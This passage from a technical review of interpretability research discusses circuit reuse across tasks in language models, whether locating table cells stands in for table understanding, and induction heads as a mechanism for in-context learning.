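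### Tasks studied in one format

It is hard to predict which changes to a task will matter, so each new format needs its own test. Rewording the statements about boxes did not change the mixture of mechanisms, but replacing "Mary" with "Person Y" changed the circuit in three models. Longer lists changed how models retrieve an item, while longer repeated sequences did not affect whether the circuits transferred.

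Including many sizes in one dataset does not solve the problem if researchers report only an average. Suppose counting columns determines the answer in 90 per cent of small tables and 30 per cent of large ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 60 per cent, which is wrong for both. Zhang and colleagues used tables with 4 to 20 columns, but reported only one accuracy figure for their test with extra bars. The result could come mostly from small tables, or from columns near the left edge.

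The binding results make this a realistic concern, because position was least reliable in the middle of a long list, which is where the tenth column of twenty falls. The header "score" also gives the model a name to search by. Zhang and colleagues could check this by splitting their existing results by table size and target column. They would need new experiments for the other table formats, because they used only probes on those.

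## Whether other tasks use the same parts of the model

An explanation of how a model finds a table cell helps us understand how it handles tables in general only if the model uses the same mechanism for other tasks, such as adding up a column or comparing two rows. Researchers usually test this kind of claim by looking for components that two tasks have in common, but tasks can share components without sharing an algorithm. A shared component might do the same job in both tasks, which would support using one as a proxy for the other, but it might also do a different job in each. Or it might be general machinery that the model needs for almost everything, in which case disabling it would disrupt both tasks even if the model solves them in different ways.

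### From names to colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, responded to the complaint that each circuit explains only one task. They note that, in the worst case, a model would handle every task differently, and having a circuit for each task would be no more useful to researchers than having the full model.

The researchers started from the circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, in which some heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads steer attention away from it, and mover heads copy the other name. GPT-2 Small was poor at their second task, so they used GPT-2 Medium and first checked that the circuit existed there too. They found every kind of head in the original description. The main difference was that the negative mover head in GPT-2 Medium helps the model by lowering the score of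 the repeated name, while its counterparts in GPT-2 Small lower the score of the correct name.

In the second task, the prompt gives a worked example, then lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour one of them is. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but picked the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing.

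Working backwards from the answer with path patching, Merullo and colleagues found three steps:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" in the question has already appeared in the list.
2. Heads that the researchers call content gatherers carry information about the object in the question to the end of the prompt.
3. Mover heads attend to the three colours and copy one of them.

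When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, close to guessing. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9 per cent.

To compare the circuits, they kept the top 2 per cent of heads at each stage of the search. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78 per cent) were in both. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and the negative mover were only in the name circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the colour circuit.

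The researchers chose the coloured-objects task because they had noticed that it called for a similar strategy, picking one item from a list of candidates in the prompt, so the result does not estimate how much two tasks typically share. They also examined two less similar tasks: giving a later year (the greater-than task) and naming a country's capital. The original indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small has almost nothing in common with the published greater-than circuit for that model, and the overlap in GPT-2 Medium was also small.

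Part of this contrast comes from what the researchers counted. They searched for the name and colour circuits among attention heads only, but included MLP blocks for the other two tasks. Half of the greater-than circuit consists of MLP blocks, which could not have matched anything in the name circuit. Counting only heads gives a fairer comparison:

| Task | Share of its circuit also in the name circuit | Share of its heads |
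|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | 25 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
| Capitals | 4 of 16 | 4 of 7 |
| Greater-than | 3 of 18 | 3 of 9 |

The colour task still has the largest overlap, but the overlap for the other two tasks is no longer negligible. Four of the heads that copy names and colours also help produce the names of capitals.

### Predicting a repair

The inhibition heads were active on the colour task but did not help, because they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example, and so did not steer the mover heads towards the right colour. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if the inhibition heads could work as they did in the name task, making them attend to the wrong colours should make the mover heads attend less to those colours. They therefore forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two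 wrong answers.

| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes, but the rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The researchers used the right answer, which the model had failed to produce, to decide where to point the heads. Since the negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, pointing it at wrong answers was almost certain to help.

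The inhibition heads provide better evidence because they work mainly through other heads. After the researchers redirected them, the mover heads attended 8.7 per cent less to the wrong colours on average and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. One of the inhibition heads also affects the output directly, but not enough to explain the improvement.

The successful prediction is stronger evidence than the 78 per cent overlap, which would also occur if the heads did unrelated work in the two tasks or if the model needed them for everything. The prediction was about a state that the model does not enter on its own, and it could easily have failed. If the inhibition heads had carried other information in colour prompts, redirecting them might have left the mover heads unaffected or made them perform worse. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the link between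 the two kinds of head works the same way in both tasks.

The result would be more convincing with a control in which the researchers forced other heads from the same layers to attend to the wrong colours. It also covers only one pair of tasks in one model. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But several of the top heads in GPT-2 XL acted as mover heads on both tasks, so larger models may use the same algorithm across tasks but carry it out with different heads.

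### Heads that find the next item

Some of the best evidence of reuse comes from ordered sequences such as days and numbers. GPT-2 Small completes "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" with "Tuesday". In a LessWrong post, Gould, Ho and colleagues looked for attention heads that pushed the right day above the other six on all seven versions of this prompt, and found only one, head 1 in layer 9. The same head picked out the right month for 11 of the 12 months. When they reduced the model to a few components around this head and made the head attend to the number in the prompt, the reduced model gave the next number correctly 83 times out of 100, although the full model did badly on the same prompts.

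Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, then searched for such heads in other models, testing each head on eight kinds of sequence, including numerals, number words, days, months and letters. They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the items, it scored the next item higher than any other in the sequence. They found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2.

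The head also appears to use a common representation across sequences. A probe trained on numerals to read the last digit gave the right value for 94 of 102 items from the other sequences. The vectors for "32" and "February", for instance, both contain a feature that represents 2. By adding and subtracting these digit features, the researchers could often make the head treat one number or month as another. The same edits did not work for days or letters, so the digit features can't fully explain the head's behavior.

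A successor head can also perform other tasks. In ordinary text, finding the next item in a sequence accounted for about 38 per cent of the improvement that the successor head in Pythia-1.4B made to the model's predictions. The head also copied earlier words, predicted items further along a sequence than the next one, and completed acronyms, for example by continuing "Microsoft Test Manager (" with "MT". Finding this head in circuits for both acronyms and counting therefore would not show that completing acronyms involves counting.

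Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, examined how successor heads work with the rest of the model. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts containing numerals, number words or months, such as a list of people born in February, March and April, followed by one more name. The circuits for all three kinds of sequence shared a chain of heads. One head in layer 4 detects that items follow each other in order, one in layer 7 passes this on to the last token, and the successor head in layer 9 attends to the latest item. Removing any of these heads from a circuit lowered its performance by 28 to 73 per cent.

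Even here, the successor head may not be the main component that finds the next item. In most prompts, the right answer appeared only after the MLP block in layer 9, and Lan and colleagues suggest that this block is mainly responsible. The head might only strengthen the result or serve as a backup.

They extended the comparison to arithmetic in Llama-2-7B. Removing the heads they had found for any one of the three sequences made the model fail on 92 to 100 per cent of two-digit additions and subtractions. Removing random heads made it fail on 33 per cent of the additions and 20 per cent of the subtractions. They conclude that arithmetic and sequences share circuits. The comparison with random heads cannot rule out another explanation, that the model needs those heads to process nearly any prompt.

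In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) found that similar string-editing operations have overlapping circuits, and that these circuits can be combined to represent more complex operations. Ideally, the circuits for atomic tasks would overlap and combine in the same way.

### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of reuse did not separate a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. They compared six tasks, most of them unrelated: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They tested five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

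For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the model's components and kept the top 10 per cent as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit S consists of the components that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. They then calculated three quantities.

Reuse measures consistency, meaning how far the same components recur across examples of one task. If Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i,

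reuse = average of (components in both S and Cᵢ) / (components in Cᵢ)

If a prompt's circuit has 24 components and 18 of them are in the task circuit, that prompt scores 0.75.

Necessity compares removing the task circuit with removing a random set of the same size, drawn from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without S) / normal accuracy

For example, if accuracy is normally 80 per cent, and falls to 60 without the random set and to 20 without the task circuit, necessity is (60 − 20) / 80 = 0.5.

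The specificity gap shows whether a circuit matters more to its own task than the circuits for other tasks do. If D(A, B) is the drop in accuracy on task A after removing the circuit for task B, then

gap for A = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other five tasks

Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of additions right, and removing the addition circuit lowers this to 20 per cent, a drop of 70 points. Removing the circuits for the other five tasks, one at a time, lowers accuracy on addition by 75, 70, 60, 65 and 70 points, an average of 68, which is only 2 points less. The addition circuit is important for addition, but hardly more so than the circuits for other tasks, such as naming indirect objects.

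### Components recur, neurons are specific

Li and Subramani ran the full comparison with two gradient-based methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP). They ran it at two levels of detail, whole heads and MLP blocks, and individual neurons inside MLP blocks. The table gives the median for reuse and averages for the other two measures.

| Parts | Method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
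|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the same components recur across examples, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. The 5.4-point gap between the two comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points. In the other three models, the gap was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

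Neurons show the opposite pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the neurons in the addition circuit eliminated the model's accuracy on addition, while removing the neurons for another task reduced it by 26 to 31 per cent. But few neurons recur across a task's prompts. Each prompt's circuit in this model has about 24,000 neurons, while a task circuit has only about 2,200 on average. Describing what the neurons in a task circuit do would therefore leave out most of what the model used on any particular prompt.

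Indirect objects were an exception, because removing their neuron circuit did not change accuracy. A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Li and Subramani used features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned directions. Removing the features common to most prompts left the model's answers intact, but removing each prompt's own top features greatly lowered the probability of the right name. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template and that the features for choosing a name vary between prompts. Overall, the autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

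The results depend little on how the researchers removed components. Setting activations to their average instead of zero gave gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

High consistency is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same components can recur across a task's examples before the model has learned to do the task. Li and Subramani tracked another model, OLMo 2 1B, during training and found that reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the total. For much of training, the model did no better than chance on most of the tasks.

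The choice of method affects which components are included in a circuit more than the choice of task does. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average similarity of 0.56. If one team studies addition with RelP and another studies indirect objects with EAP-IG, their circuits may differ mostly because of the methods.

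### The part played by MLP blocks

Much of the overlap at the component level comes from MLP blocks. EAP-IG placed all 28 of Llama-3.2-3B's MLP blocks in the circuit for every addition prompt, and the addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 24 of that model's 26. A model probably could not do any of the six tasks after losing nearly all its MLP blocks, so a gap close to zero was likely from the start.

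This also weakens the random control. Li and Subramani meant to match the random sets to the circuits by component type, but when a circuit contains almost every MLP block, too few are left outside it. The random sets for those circuits must contain more heads and fewer MLP blocks than the circuits do, which probably makes the circuits look more necessary than they are.

In further tests, the researchers separated the components common to both circuits in each pair of tasks from those exclusive to one, this time counting only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. Removing the common components did the most damage on every task but addition. When the researchers removed the components exclusive to addition, the models lost 95 per cent of their accuracy on addition and only 25 per cent on the other tasks. So some sets of whole components are specific to a task, even though the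 full circuits are not.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, where heads often attend when no other token is relevant to them. Another attends to the tokens that matter in each prompt. About a third of its attention goes to the digits in addition problems, and nearly half to the names in indirect-object prompts. This second head is general-purpose, but it is more interesting than a component that only keeps the model running, because collecting the relevant tokens is part of how the model does each task.

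Li and Subramani suggest that reuse may be a strength of the model as well as a problem for researchers. A model might learn a few operations for retrieving and linking items and apply them in situations it has never seen. This could be how it generalizes, including when it picks up a new task from examples in the prompt. The shared components would then be worth studying for their own sake. Findings about cell location might apply well beyond tables, but they might not explain what is distinctive about tables.

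### Whether the two studies disagree

Merullo and colleagues regard shared heads as a sign of a shared algorithm, while Li and Subramani warn against this inference. Their evidence is compatible, because they measured different things:

| | Merullo and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 Medium | Five larger models |
| Tasks | A pair chosen for its similarity | Six tasks, most of them unrelated |
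| Parts in the main comparison | Attention heads | Heads and MLP blocks |
| Overlap between two tasks | 0.78 | 0.56 on average with EAP-IG |
| Main test | Redirect heads and check the effect on later heads | Remove each circuit and compare the damage |

The larger study shows that a figure like 78 per cent is hard to interpret without comparisons to unrelated tasks. Merullo and colleagues made such comparisons and found much less overlap. Their figure also excludes MLP blocks, which account for much of the overlap in the larger study, so the objection applies less strongly to it. The repair is hard to explain if the inhibition heads only keep the model running, because there would then be no reason to expect the mover heads to attend less to exactly the colours the researchers had chosen.

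Data from the larger study could help settle how far the earlier result extends. Its six tasks include identifying indirect objects and answering questions about coloured objects, although the colour questions are multiple-choice. If these two tasks share many more attention heads with each other than either does with addition, that would support the idea of a common method for choosing among candidates. To test this, researchers would have to leave out the MLP blocks and check the result with both attribution methods.

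The heads that match row names in tables in Qwen3-4B also matter for questions about several cells, but this alone does not show that they do the same job there. One useful control would be to remove them while the model adds two numbers that are not in a table. If this hurts performance as much as it does on table questions, the heads are probably general-purpose.

A stronger test would be to predict a specific wrong answer, just as a repair was predicted in the colour experiment. Suppose a table gives Alice a score of 82, Ben 67 and Carla 91, and the question asks for the total of Alice's and Carla's scores. If the model uses the row heads to find the cells before adding them, making those heads match "Alice" in the question to "Ben" in the table should change the answer from the correct 173 to 158.

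## Whether locating a cell stands for understanding a table

Even if a model finds cells the same way whenever it needs one, finding cells might be only a small part of what it does with tables. How well the task stands for understanding a table therefore depends on how much of that understanding it covers, a problem psychologists also face when they write tests.

### Construct validity

Psychologists can't measure intelligence directly, so they infer it from test scores. They call such an abstract quantity a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is supposed to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs and applies two checks from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Scores on different tests of one ability should correlate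 with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

A test can fail by leaving out part of the ability it is meant to measure, like an arithmetic exam that contains only addition. It can also measure something extra, like an arithmetic exam with word problems so long that it partly tests reading. The psychologist Samuel Messick called these failures construct under-representation and construct-irrelevant variance.

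Both risks are common in tests of language models. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but only 53 per cent gave evidence that it did so. Bean and colleagues advise researchers to state which aspects of an ability a benchmark leaves out, and to measure the parts of a composite ability separately.

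A benchmark is useful if its scores track a broader ability for any reason, but a proxy task in mechanistic interpretability must also help explain what produces that ability. Children's height predicts how well they read because taller children tend to be older, but studying how bones grow explains nothing about reading. Similarly, accuracy at locating cells could predict accuracy on every other table task because better models are better at most things. The mechanism for locating cells might still explain very little about how a model compares or adds their values.

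### What the cell-location data leaves out

The table below lists some skills people expect of a reader of tables, with example questions about a small table of names, hobbies, cities and scores. The last column shows whether Zhang and colleagues describe anything of that kind in their data.

| What the model has to do | Example | In the data |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cell from its two headers | What is the score of Alice? | Yes |
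| Find several such cells | What are the scores of Alice and Carla? | Yes, in the follow-up |
| Work out which column matters | Who did best? | No |
| Compare values | Did Alice score higher than Ben? | No |
| Combine values | What is the average score? | No |
| Select rows by a condition | Who scored above 80? | No |
| Read headers with several levels | What was Alice's second score in spring, if "spring" spans two columns? | No |
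| Deal with missing values | What is Ben's score, if the cell is blank? | No |
| Judge a statement | Is it true that only one person scored above 90? | No |

Some of these additions would probably leave the counting mechanism intact. A blank cell in a Markdown table still has a bar on each side, so a model that counts bars would still find the right column. A merged header is more of a problem because in HTML, a header that spans two columns appears only once, with an attribute giving its width. A model that only counted closing tags would place every later header one column too far to the left.

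"Who did best?" is also difficult because the model has to connect doing well with scores and treat a high score as good, which would be wrong in golf. In the tables that Zhang and colleagues generated, the values are random, so the meaning of the entries is almost irrelevant. Consistently replacing every word in a table and its question with a nonsense string would not change the correct procedure for finding the cell. The task can show how a model handles the layout of a table, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model can identify what the table is about.

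The best argument for the proxy is still that most of the other tasks include a lookup, since a model can't average the scores without finding them. How much this matters depends on the questions people ask. A lookup is almost all that someone needs to get prices from a catalogue, but it is often only the first step in a financial analyst's work.

### The same models on real tables

The scores of models that are good at the lookup on ordinary table questions help show how much the lookup matters. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* includes four of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, in the same or closely related versions. It uses 500 questions from each of four existing datasets. WTQ has questions about Wikipedia tables, some of which require counting or comparing. HiTab and AIT-QA have tables with several levels of headers, and AIT-QA takes its tables from airlines'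 annual reports. In TabFact, the model decides whether a statement about a table is true.

| Model | Cell location | WTQ | HiTab | AIT-QA | TabFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8% | 33.0% | 30.8% | 52.0% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 50.2% | 49.0% | 57.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 52.0% | 49.6% | 60.0% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.0% | 64.6% | 68.8% | 83.6% | 85.8% |

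The four models rank in the same order in every column, which is some evidence of convergent validity. The sizes of the gaps are much less consistent. Qwen3-4B leads Llama-3.1-8B by 20 points at cell location, but by between 0.6 and 4.4 points on the real datasets.

Qwen2.5-32B is the most informative case, because it almost never fails to find a named cell and still gets more than a third of the WTQ questions wrong. If each question required five lookups and the model got each lookup right 98 per cent of the time, it would find all five cells in about 90 per cent of cases (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). Failed lookups would then explain about 10 of the 35 percentage points lost. The rest would have to come from lookups harder than those in the generated tables, from the other operations, or from answers that the marking rejects. An account of how the model finds a plainly named cell would not explain most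 of these errors.

### Attention to the right cell

*A Closer Look* also examined what happens inside 16 models as they answer these questions. To find out how narrowly a layer focuses on the table, it calculated the entropy of the layer's attention:

H = − Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of attention to the table that goes to token j. With natural logarithms, H would be about 6.9 if a layer spread its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens and 0 if it attended to a single token. In most models, entropy fell after the early layers, reached its lowest point in the middle layers and then rose again.

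In the study's main example, the question is which nation won the most gold medals. The middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B focus on the cell "China" and the header "Gold". The model may have compared the medal counts, but since the table ranks nations by medals and China is in the first row, it could also have picked the top nation without comparing anything.

To test whether models need this attention, the researchers divided the layers of five models into four equal blocks and cut off attention to the table in one block at a time. Cutting it off in the first or second block lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 percentage points, which is nearly all of it, since these models normally answer 57 to 71 per cent of questions correctly.

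The result confirms that models have to read the table early, as the three-stage account of cell location requires. It can't show how they use the table, because blocking all attention to it prevents a cell from drawing on either its own header or the bars before it. Accuracy would collapse whether the model counted columns or matched names.

The last quarter of the layers mattered much less in Llama models than in Qwen models. In TAMA, a Llama model with extra training on tables, blocking attention there lowered performance by only 6.5 points, compared with 58.8 in the first quarter. The Qwen models did badly whichever quarter the researchers blocked. This roughly fits where Zhang and colleagues locate the final stage, in which the model extracts the value. In Llama-3.1-8B this stage begins halfway through the network, so it could be over before the last quarter. In the two larger Qwen models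 they tested, it begins after about two thirds or three quarters of the layers.

The researchers then took 200 questions that required only a lookup and, for each, listed the 20 cells that received the most attention in layers 10 to 15, where attention was most focused. When the right cell received this attention (apparently meaning it was among the 20), Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 65.6 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 71.2 per cent. So even when the models attended to the right cell and didn't have to add or compare anything, about a third of their answers were wrong.

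The right cell could easily be among the 20 by chance, since 20 cells chosen at random from a table of 50 would include it 40 per cent of the time. In some of these errors, the model may therefore never have singled out the cell. In others, it may have found the value but failed to pass it on or to give it in the expected form.

*A Closer Look* also reports that the right cell was missing from the model's focus in 52.8 per cent of Llama's incorrect answers and 74.4 per cent of Qwen's. It suggests using attention to detect errors, but doesn't report how often the right cell was missing across all 200 questions. If that figure for Llama were also 52.8 per cent, checking whether its attention included the right cell wouldn't help predict whether an answer was right.

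The study provides less evidence on discriminant validity, meaning whether its findings are specific to tables. The heads that were most active on table questions largely coincided with retrieval heads, which other researchers had found to copy information from any kind of text. Much of what researchers learn from cell location may therefore be about retrieval in general. In models that route each token to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts, the middle-layer experts that handle tables overlap very little with those that handle maths. This is evidence of specialisation, but looking up a fact in a paragraph would be a more useful comparison than maths because it requires retrieval without a grid.

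### Whether cell scores and table scores move together

*NEEDLEINATABLE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) directly compares models' scores on questions about single cells with their scores on full table tasks. Its benchmark has about 287,000 single-cell questions drawn from 750 tables. Lookup questions describe the cell in words, as in "What is the result on 20 August 1960", and are close to the task of locating a cell. Coordinate questions give only numbers, such as the third row and the fourth column. The paper also tests most of the models on four sets of full table tasks: WTQ, HiTab, TabFact and a collection of maths problems about tables.

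Their results for eleven models, before any further training by the researchers, give a correlation of about 0.70 between accuracy on lookup questions and average accuracy on the full tasks. For coordinate questions, the correlation is about 0.81, although this depends heavily on the three strongest models. With so few models, both figures are rough. The scores do tend to move together, but four of the models have nearly the same lookup accuracy and very different results on the full tasks:

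| Model | Lookup questions | Full tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 49.1% | 36.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 49.2% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% | 52.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 49.7% | 67.2% |

QwQ-32B was trained to reason at length before answering, which probably helps more with the full tasks than with a simple lookup.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues emphasise instead that models do much worse on single cells than on complex tasks. They suspect that the models rely on shortcuts in the familiar datasets or saw the questions in training. But the gap comes mostly from coordinate questions. Eight of the eleven models did at least as well on lookup questions as on the complex tasks. The models may still use shortcuts, but these averages are not strong evidence that they do.

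The lookup scores may also measure more than the ability to find a cell. The researchers used GPT-4o to write the questions, then had it answer them several times and discarded any where its answer didn't match the target cell. GPT-4o later got only 68.3 per cent right on a sample of the remaining questions. It had presumably found nearly all of those cells before, so most of its errors may reflect chance variation between attempts, the required answer format or strict marking.

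### Training on cells

If understanding a table depends on finding cells, training a model to find them should also improve its performance on other table tasks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested this by training two models on 12,000 questions about cells, with step-by-step answers written by GPT-4o.

| Model | Lookup questions | Coordinate questions | Full tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 47.6% | 9.5% | 52.0% |
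| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 58.4% | 10.8% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 65.7% | 6.2% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 66.5% | 8.4% | 65.4% |

They conclude that the ability to find cells is the "very foundation" of more advanced table tasks. The results for Qwen fit this reasonably well, although its accuracy on TabFact fell by almost 9 points. The results for Llama don't fit, because its accuracy rose by 17 points on the full tasks but by less than 1 point on lookup questions, so what it learned was not mainly how to find cells.

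In a further experiment, training Llama on coordinate questions alone raised its accuracy on WTQ to 67.3 per cent, from a baseline that the paper gives as 49.9 per cent in one place and 52.9 per cent in another. Yet its accuracy on coordinate questions, averaged over tables of seven sizes, fell from 14.2 to 13.2 per cent.

The models may instead have learned how to set out an answer. The training examples showed them how to work through a table in small steps. The researchers also marked the full tasks on the last 30 characters of the output, so a model that learned to finish with the answer would gain points without understanding tables any better. In one of the worked answers printed in the paper, GPT-4o counts correctly to the 26th column but then gives the column's header, "Core County", instead of the value, "Waterford".

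The researchers could separate these explanations by training the same models on 12,000 step-by-step answers unrelated to tables. If accuracy on the full tasks rose just as much, practice with cells would explain little of the original gain.

### What "understanding" could mean

Whether locating a cell covers enough of understanding a table also depends on what counts as understanding. People who accept the same experimental results may still disagree about that.

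On the most practical view, a model understands tables if it reliably gives the right answers. This is easy to test and avoids arguments about what is happening inside the model. By this standard, Qwen2.5-32B understands small generated tables very well and real ones moderately well. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which perform well on table tasks still cite values incorrectly or leave them out. These errors don't necessarily show a lack of understanding, since people also misread tables they understand.

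Reliable answers can also come from a poor method. A model that always named the first nation in a ranking would be right about every table sorted by medals but would fail on tables sorted alphabetically. This is a reason to look for an internal representation of rows and columns that the system uses to reach its answers. The older study *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* (2024) similarly links understanding a table's structure to perceiving its two-dimensional layout. It tests this behaviorally, with questions about the absolute and relative positions of cells, rows and columns.

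Cell location is a much better proxy for understanding in this sense than in the first. Zhang and colleagues found that a column count is present at the bars, that extra bars before the target disrupt the answer, and that shifting a column's representation can move the answer to another column. A defender of machine understanding could argue that this is what it means to have a model of the grid.

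A sceptic could reply that a count which restarts on every line is a way of reading a string, and that a short program could do the same without understanding anything. The two sides agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether keeping track of a structure is enough for understanding, or whether the system must also grasp what the structure is for. More experiments on cell location can't resolve that, because the task can be done without knowing what a score is.

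The third sense is more demanding. Someone who understands a table can use the same knowledge in many ways: to find Alice's score, say which column it is in, read the value below it, or notice that a row has one entry too many. Coordinate questions test part of this ability. Llama-3.1-8B is one of the models in which Zhang and colleagues report the same core findings about columns. On ordinary Markdown tables, it correctly answered 67.3 per cent of the lookup questions in the *NEEDLEINATABLE* benchmark, but only 10.4 per cent of the coordinate questions.

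The model may have a count that it can use to find a cell but can't connect to the words "fourth column". But the failure could also come from the rows. Real tables often have dozens of rows, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that models find rows by name rather than by number. The benchmark also counts the header as the first row, so a model that started counting at the first row of data would be wrong every time.

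Table size and reasoning also make a large difference. Qwen2.5-7B answered 26.4 per cent of the coordinate questions correctly on tables with 8 rows and 8 columns, but only 2.9 per cent on tables with 32 of each. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning, scored 73.3 and 51.2 per cent on the same two sizes. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do much better. If they do so by counting columns in their written reasoning, one could say either that they understand the grid or that they have found a way to manage without an internal model of it.

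A question with a named row and a numbered column, such as "What is the fourth entry in Alice's row?", would test the column count separately from the problem with rows. Wang, Zheng and colleagues included questions like this in their training data but report no separate accuracy for them. If a model that counts bars internally still failed on such questions in small tables, this would be good evidence that it can use the count for lookups but not for much else.

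## Copying repeated text and learning from examples in the prompt

It is hard to say how much of table understanding consists of finding cells, partly because the explanation of how models locate cells is so new. Researchers have had longer to examine a similar claim about in-context learning, a language model's ability to use the earlier part of a prompt to predict what comes next. In 2022, a group at the AI company Anthropic proposed that a small mechanism that copies repeated text might account for most of this ability. Later experiments confirmed that the mechanism exists, but found that it accounts for much less of in-context learning when that ability is measured differently.

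### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

The narrow task is to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. After "lamp river seven cloud lamp", the model should predict "river". The words are random, so the model can't know from its training data what follows "lamp". Two attention heads in different layers solve the task together:

1. At "river", a previous-token head attends to the position just before it and adds information about "lamp" to the residual stream. The vector at "river" now indicates which word came before it.
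2. At the second "lamp", an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches the keys of tokens preceded by "lamp". The head therefore attends to "river".
3. The induction head copies "river" to the output by raising its logit.

This takes at least two layers, because an attention head compares only the vectors at two positions, and the vector at "river" contains no information about "lamp" until an earlier head adds it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) accordingly found no induction heads in one-layer models.

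They define an induction head by what it does on repeated random text: it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence, and it raises that token's logit. The usual score measures only the attention:

induction score = average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that came after it in the first copy

A head that always put all its attention there would score 1. The definition allows more than one way of finding the right token. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of heads that look up the position of the first "lamp" and then attend to the next position.

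### The claim of 2022

Olsson and colleagues suggested that similar heads could also complete looser patterns, in which the items resemble each other without being identical. Such a head could translate a sentence by finding the matching word in another language and then moving to the word after it. Their hypothesis was that heads of this kind perform most in-context learning in large models. They described their evidence as preliminary and indirect, and gave six arguments based on 34 models:

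1. Induction heads form early in training, in the same short period in which in-context learning suddenly improves.
2. Changing the architecture so that induction heads can form more easily also changes when in-context learning improves.
3. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduces in-context learning.
4. Some heads that copy random sequences also do more abstract things. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one such head matched words across English, French and German.
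5. In very small models, the researchers could work out from the weights how induction heads operate, and the same method could in principle work on more abstract information.
6. Large models go through the same changes as small ones, so the simplest assumption is that they use the same mechanism.

The second argument rests on a neat experiment. The researchers let each head mix the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

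new key = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

For each head, the model learns a number s between 0 and 1. A single head can then find tokens preceded by "lamp" without help from an earlier layer. As the hypothesis predicts, one-layer models developed in-context learning with this change, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier. The experiment shows that this kind of matching is enough for a large improvement, but a bigger model might have other ways to achieve it.

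Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence by the type of model. Attention-only models have no MLP blocks.

| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

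The causal evidence comes mainly from removing heads, which the researchers did not do in their series of larger models. They also gave a rival explanation, that other heads that work together across layers might form at the same time as induction heads and could matter more in large models.

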